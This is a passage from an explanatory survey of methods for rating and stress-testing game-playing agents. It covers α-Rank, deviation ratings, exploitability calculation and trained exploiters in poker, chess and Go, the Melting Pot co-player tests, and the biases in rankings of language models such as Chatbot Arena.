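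In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the population spends a third of its time on each policy. When rock is copied and selection is strong, only scissors can replace paper, but either rock can replace scissors, so the population leaves scissors twice as quickly as it leaves paper. Paper again takes the lead, with 2/5 of the time, while scissors and each of the two rocks get 1/5.

α-Rank's computing time is polynomial in the number of combinations of policies. But with $k$ policies for each of $N$ players there are $k^N$ combinations, so six players with ten policies each have a million. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019), in *α^α-Rank*, argue that this makes the original method impractical beyond a small number of players. Their approximate version handled about 33 million combinations.

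Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, introduced the first rating that ignores copies in games with any number of players and any payoffs. Imagine a referee who draws a policy for each player from a joint distribution $\sigma$ that everyone knows. Before the draw, any player may opt out and commit to a policy of their own. If nobody can gain by opting out, $\sigma$ is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. The deviation rating of policy $a'$ for player $p$ is the average change in that player's payoff from opting out to play it:

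$$r_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big]$$

$G_p$ is the player's payoff, $a$ is the combination of policies the referee draws, and $a_{-p}$ is the other players' part of it. No rating can be above 0, and a rating of −0.5 means that a player who always uses that policy, instead of the one the referee draws, scores half a point less per game on average.

Many distributions satisfy the definition, so the algorithm chooses the one that minimizes the gain from opting out. It makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings of the policies at that level, and repeats this for the rest. A copy has the same gain from opting out as the original, so adding it doesn't change the ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, all the ratings are 0, with or without a copied rock.

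| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | Can copies change other ratings? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | Match results, even if some pairs never met | One number per player, which predicts win rates | Yes | Very low |
| Nash averaging | Results of every pairing in a two-player zero-sum game | Average result against an equilibrium mixture | No | One zero-sum equilibrium |
| α-Rank | Payoffs for every combination, with any number of players | Long-run share of time for each combination | Yes | Grows exponentially with the number of players |
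| Deviation ratings | The same as α-Rank | What a player loses by insisting on each policy | No | At most one linear program per policy, each covering every combination |

A training process can also use ratings to choose which policies to keep. Marris and colleagues started with eight random policies per player and, in each round, replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, choosing by either deviation rating or plain average brought the population closer to equilibrium. In Sheriff, a general-sum negotiation game, only choosing by deviation rating did so. The new policies were random rather than trained, so it is unclear how much this method would help a league of learning agents.

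Apart from Elo, all these methods need a complete table of results. Two pools of 100 policies make 10,000 pairings, and adding one policy to each pool makes 201 more. Each pairing may need many matches. If no entry in the table is wrong by more than $\tau$, a player at the computed equilibrium can gain at most $2\tau$ by switching to another policy in its pool. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) tightens this bound by counting errors only against opponents that the equilibrium uses. It runs most of its simulations on those entries and predicts the rest with a trained model. In three test games the new bounds were four to six times tighter. Even an accurate table, however, doesn't measure how a policy performs against opponents outside the pools.

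### Computing the worst case exactly

Exploitability doesn't depend on the pool, because it covers every possible opponent. The usual way to calculate it is to go through the whole game and find the best reply in each situation. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has $9.17\times10^{17}$ states, so this would take about ten years at three billion states a second.

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found a much faster way to calculate a best response. A poker player can't see the opponent's cards, so those cards have almost no effect on the probability that the player makes a given series of bets. Their algorithm therefore follows only the public events (the bets and the shared cards) and evaluates all of a player's possible hands (up to 1,326) together. At the end of the game, it sorts the hands by strength. It then needs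 only the total probability of weaker, equal and stronger opposing hands, corrected because the two players can't hold the same card. The algorithm also merges situations that differ only in suit and processes separate parts of the game in parallel.

Researchers used this method to measure the exploitability of more than three dozen poker strategies, which took ten years of processor time in total. Strategies with lower exploitability did not always do better in tournaments, which reward winning more from weak players. Researchers have since found a strategy for this game so close to equilibrium that a human lifetime of play would not be enough to show that it can be beaten.

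Rudolph and colleagues reduced the time to between 30 and 90 seconds for the five games in their 7,000-run comparison, and released the code. They argue that direct matches are a poor substitute, partly because different studies use different opponents.

Calculating exploitability exactly is not feasible for no-limit hold'em or Go. Even if it were, the result might not be very informative for a deterministic game such as chess. *Approximate exploitability* notes that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The paper suggests also measuring how much training an attacker needs.

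### Training an exploiter instead

In larger games, researchers use an attacker that may not be the best response. Its winnings give only a lower bound:

$$u(\pi_{\text{attacker}}, \pi) - v^* \;\le\; \text{expl}(\pi)$$

*OpenHoldem* (2020) describes two kinds of attacker for no-limit hold'em. Local best response looks one action ahead and assumes that both players will only check or call from then on. The alternative is to train a reinforcement learning agent against the frozen program. *Approximate exploitability* combines learning with search and compares the result with local best response on three very simple poker policies whose exact worst cases are known. The figures are in big blinds per game, added over both positions:

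| Victim | Exact worst case | Local best response | Trained attacker with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Each attacker missed about a third of what it could have won from one of the victims. Local best response did well against the player that always calls because the attack's assumption about the rest of the hand was exactly right. Running both attacks and reporting the higher figure gives a better bound than either attack alone.

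A failed attack may mean only that the attacker was weak. *Approximate exploitability* reports attacks on a chess program trained in the style of AlphaZero. The attacker learned to beat a version from 50,000 training steps but not versions from 100,000 steps or more. The later program's network was still weak without search, and lost to the lowest level of Stockfish. The researchers think the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The team that attacked KataGo avoided this problem by training its adversary against weaker versions of KataGo first.

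What a successful attack shows about robustness depends on how it wins. The same method beat an AlphaZero-style Go program, no matter how much the program searched, by exploiting how computers score the final board. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and counted the game as a win for the program. The attack exposed a real flaw under the rules the program was playing by, but it doesn't show that the program can be outplayed in ordinary Go.

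### What a report of an attack should state

Readers need to know what access the attacker had, because an attacker with a copy of the victim's program might succeed where one without it fails. In *Approximate exploitability*, the attacker could consult the victim's policy to work out which hidden cards the victim was likely to hold.

The report should also give the computation used, both in total and as a share of the victim's. The attacks on the chess and Go programs each ran for about a day, using 64 specialised chips to play games and four to learn. Even in tiny Leduc poker, training an attacker took 150 seconds and an exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second, so there is little reason to train an attacker where the exact calculation is possible.

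Win rates depend on both players' search budgets. One adversary won far fewer games against a defended KataGo when KataGo searched more, so reporting its win rate without the search setting would have been misleading.

An attack that succeeds after 99 others have failed still reveals a real weakness, provided that fresh games confirm it, though one that was hard to find. A single failed attack, however, provides little evidence of robustness. The researchers repeated their failed chess attack and got similar results, but they hadn't tuned its settings because of the cost, so they had tested only one configuration. The number of test games also matters. An attacker that wins none of 50 games could still have a true win rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

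Testers who compare two agents by attacking them with equal effort should report the attackers' win rates at several points in the attackers' training. One agent might resist for the first day and then lose every game, while the other loses some games from the start.

### Tests with unfamiliar co-players

In general-sum games, an agent may face an opponent that tries to hurt it, but it may also fail to cooperate with a willing partner or let others take advantage of it. In 2021, DeepMind released Melting Pot, a set of multiplayer tests designed for such games.

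Developers can train their agents in one of Melting Pot's games in any way they like, but without the co-players used in the test. The test mixes their agents with "background" agents that no longer learn. DeepMind trained most of the background agents by reinforcement learning, often with altered rewards, so that some cooperate readily and others take advantage of cooperators. The tested agents are in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others. The score is the average reward per tested agent.

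The conclusions depend heavily on how the designers chose the background agents. An agent that does well with a partner who punishes selfishness immediately may do badly with one who waits. Background agents trained by methods similar to those used for the tested agents may also share habits with them that people don't have. The background agents are frozen, so they can't discover over many matches how to exploit an agent, as the extorters did in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A high score may also come from exploiting cooperative partners, because the partners' losses don't lower it. Melting Pot therefore tests average-case robustness over a chosen set of co-players.

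### When the standard moves

Many scores compare an agent with the best agents known so far. In XLand, for example, a fixed set of older policies defined a score of 100%. Adding the final agent to that set would raise the standard, so the same performance could earn a lower score.

Human players have ranked very differently in different evaluations on Atari video games. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 players, mostly programs, on 54 games, and humans tied for first place. In 2025, Marris and colleagues rated 20 players, including newer programs, and humans came 18th by plain average and seventh by deviation rating. The three ranks aren't directly comparable, because the rating method and the games' weights changed as well as the programs.

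Better tests often depend on better agents. A Go position with a large ring of stones was little use as a test until an adversary showed that KataGo misjudged it. A test that every agent passes or every agent fails can't rank them, so researchers need to look for stronger agents and more revealing tests together. To keep results comparable, they can store old agents, add each new test opponent to a permanent collection, and rate all the agents again whenever the collection changes. If an agent's rating falls only because a new rival has joined the pool, its results against the old opponents will show that its skill is unchanged.

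### Ranking language models

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, has the same problem with copies. Users submit a prompt, compare two models' answers and choose the better one, and the site turns these choices into Elo-style ratings. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) shows that redundant data can bias such ratings, by accident or on purpose. For example, someone could raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that it answers well.

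Like them, Marris and colleagues propose treating the comparison as a three-player game. Two players each choose a model and try to do better than the other, while a third chooses the prompt or task. In the version by Marris and colleagues, the third player's reward is the gap between the two models, so it looks for tasks that separate them. They applied this to August 2024 scores on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 kinds of task. Four models tied for first place: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each was especially good at a different kind of task, so their order depended on how the tasks were weighted.

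Similar questions arise when language models play games against each other. In August 2025, Google's data-science platform Kaggle held a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose models, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. A knockout includes only a few of the possible pairings, so it can't reveal a cycle, and a different draw could change who reaches the later rounds.

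A ranking from one game may not hold in another. Among the small models trained by self-play in *SPIRAL*, the negotiation specialist was the best of the three specialists at negotiation and the worst at Kuhn poker. An overall ranking therefore depends on which games the organisers include. If they averaged results over one negotiation game and five similar poker games, the average would favour the model that is best at poker, just as adding copies of rock to a set of opponents raises paper's average score.
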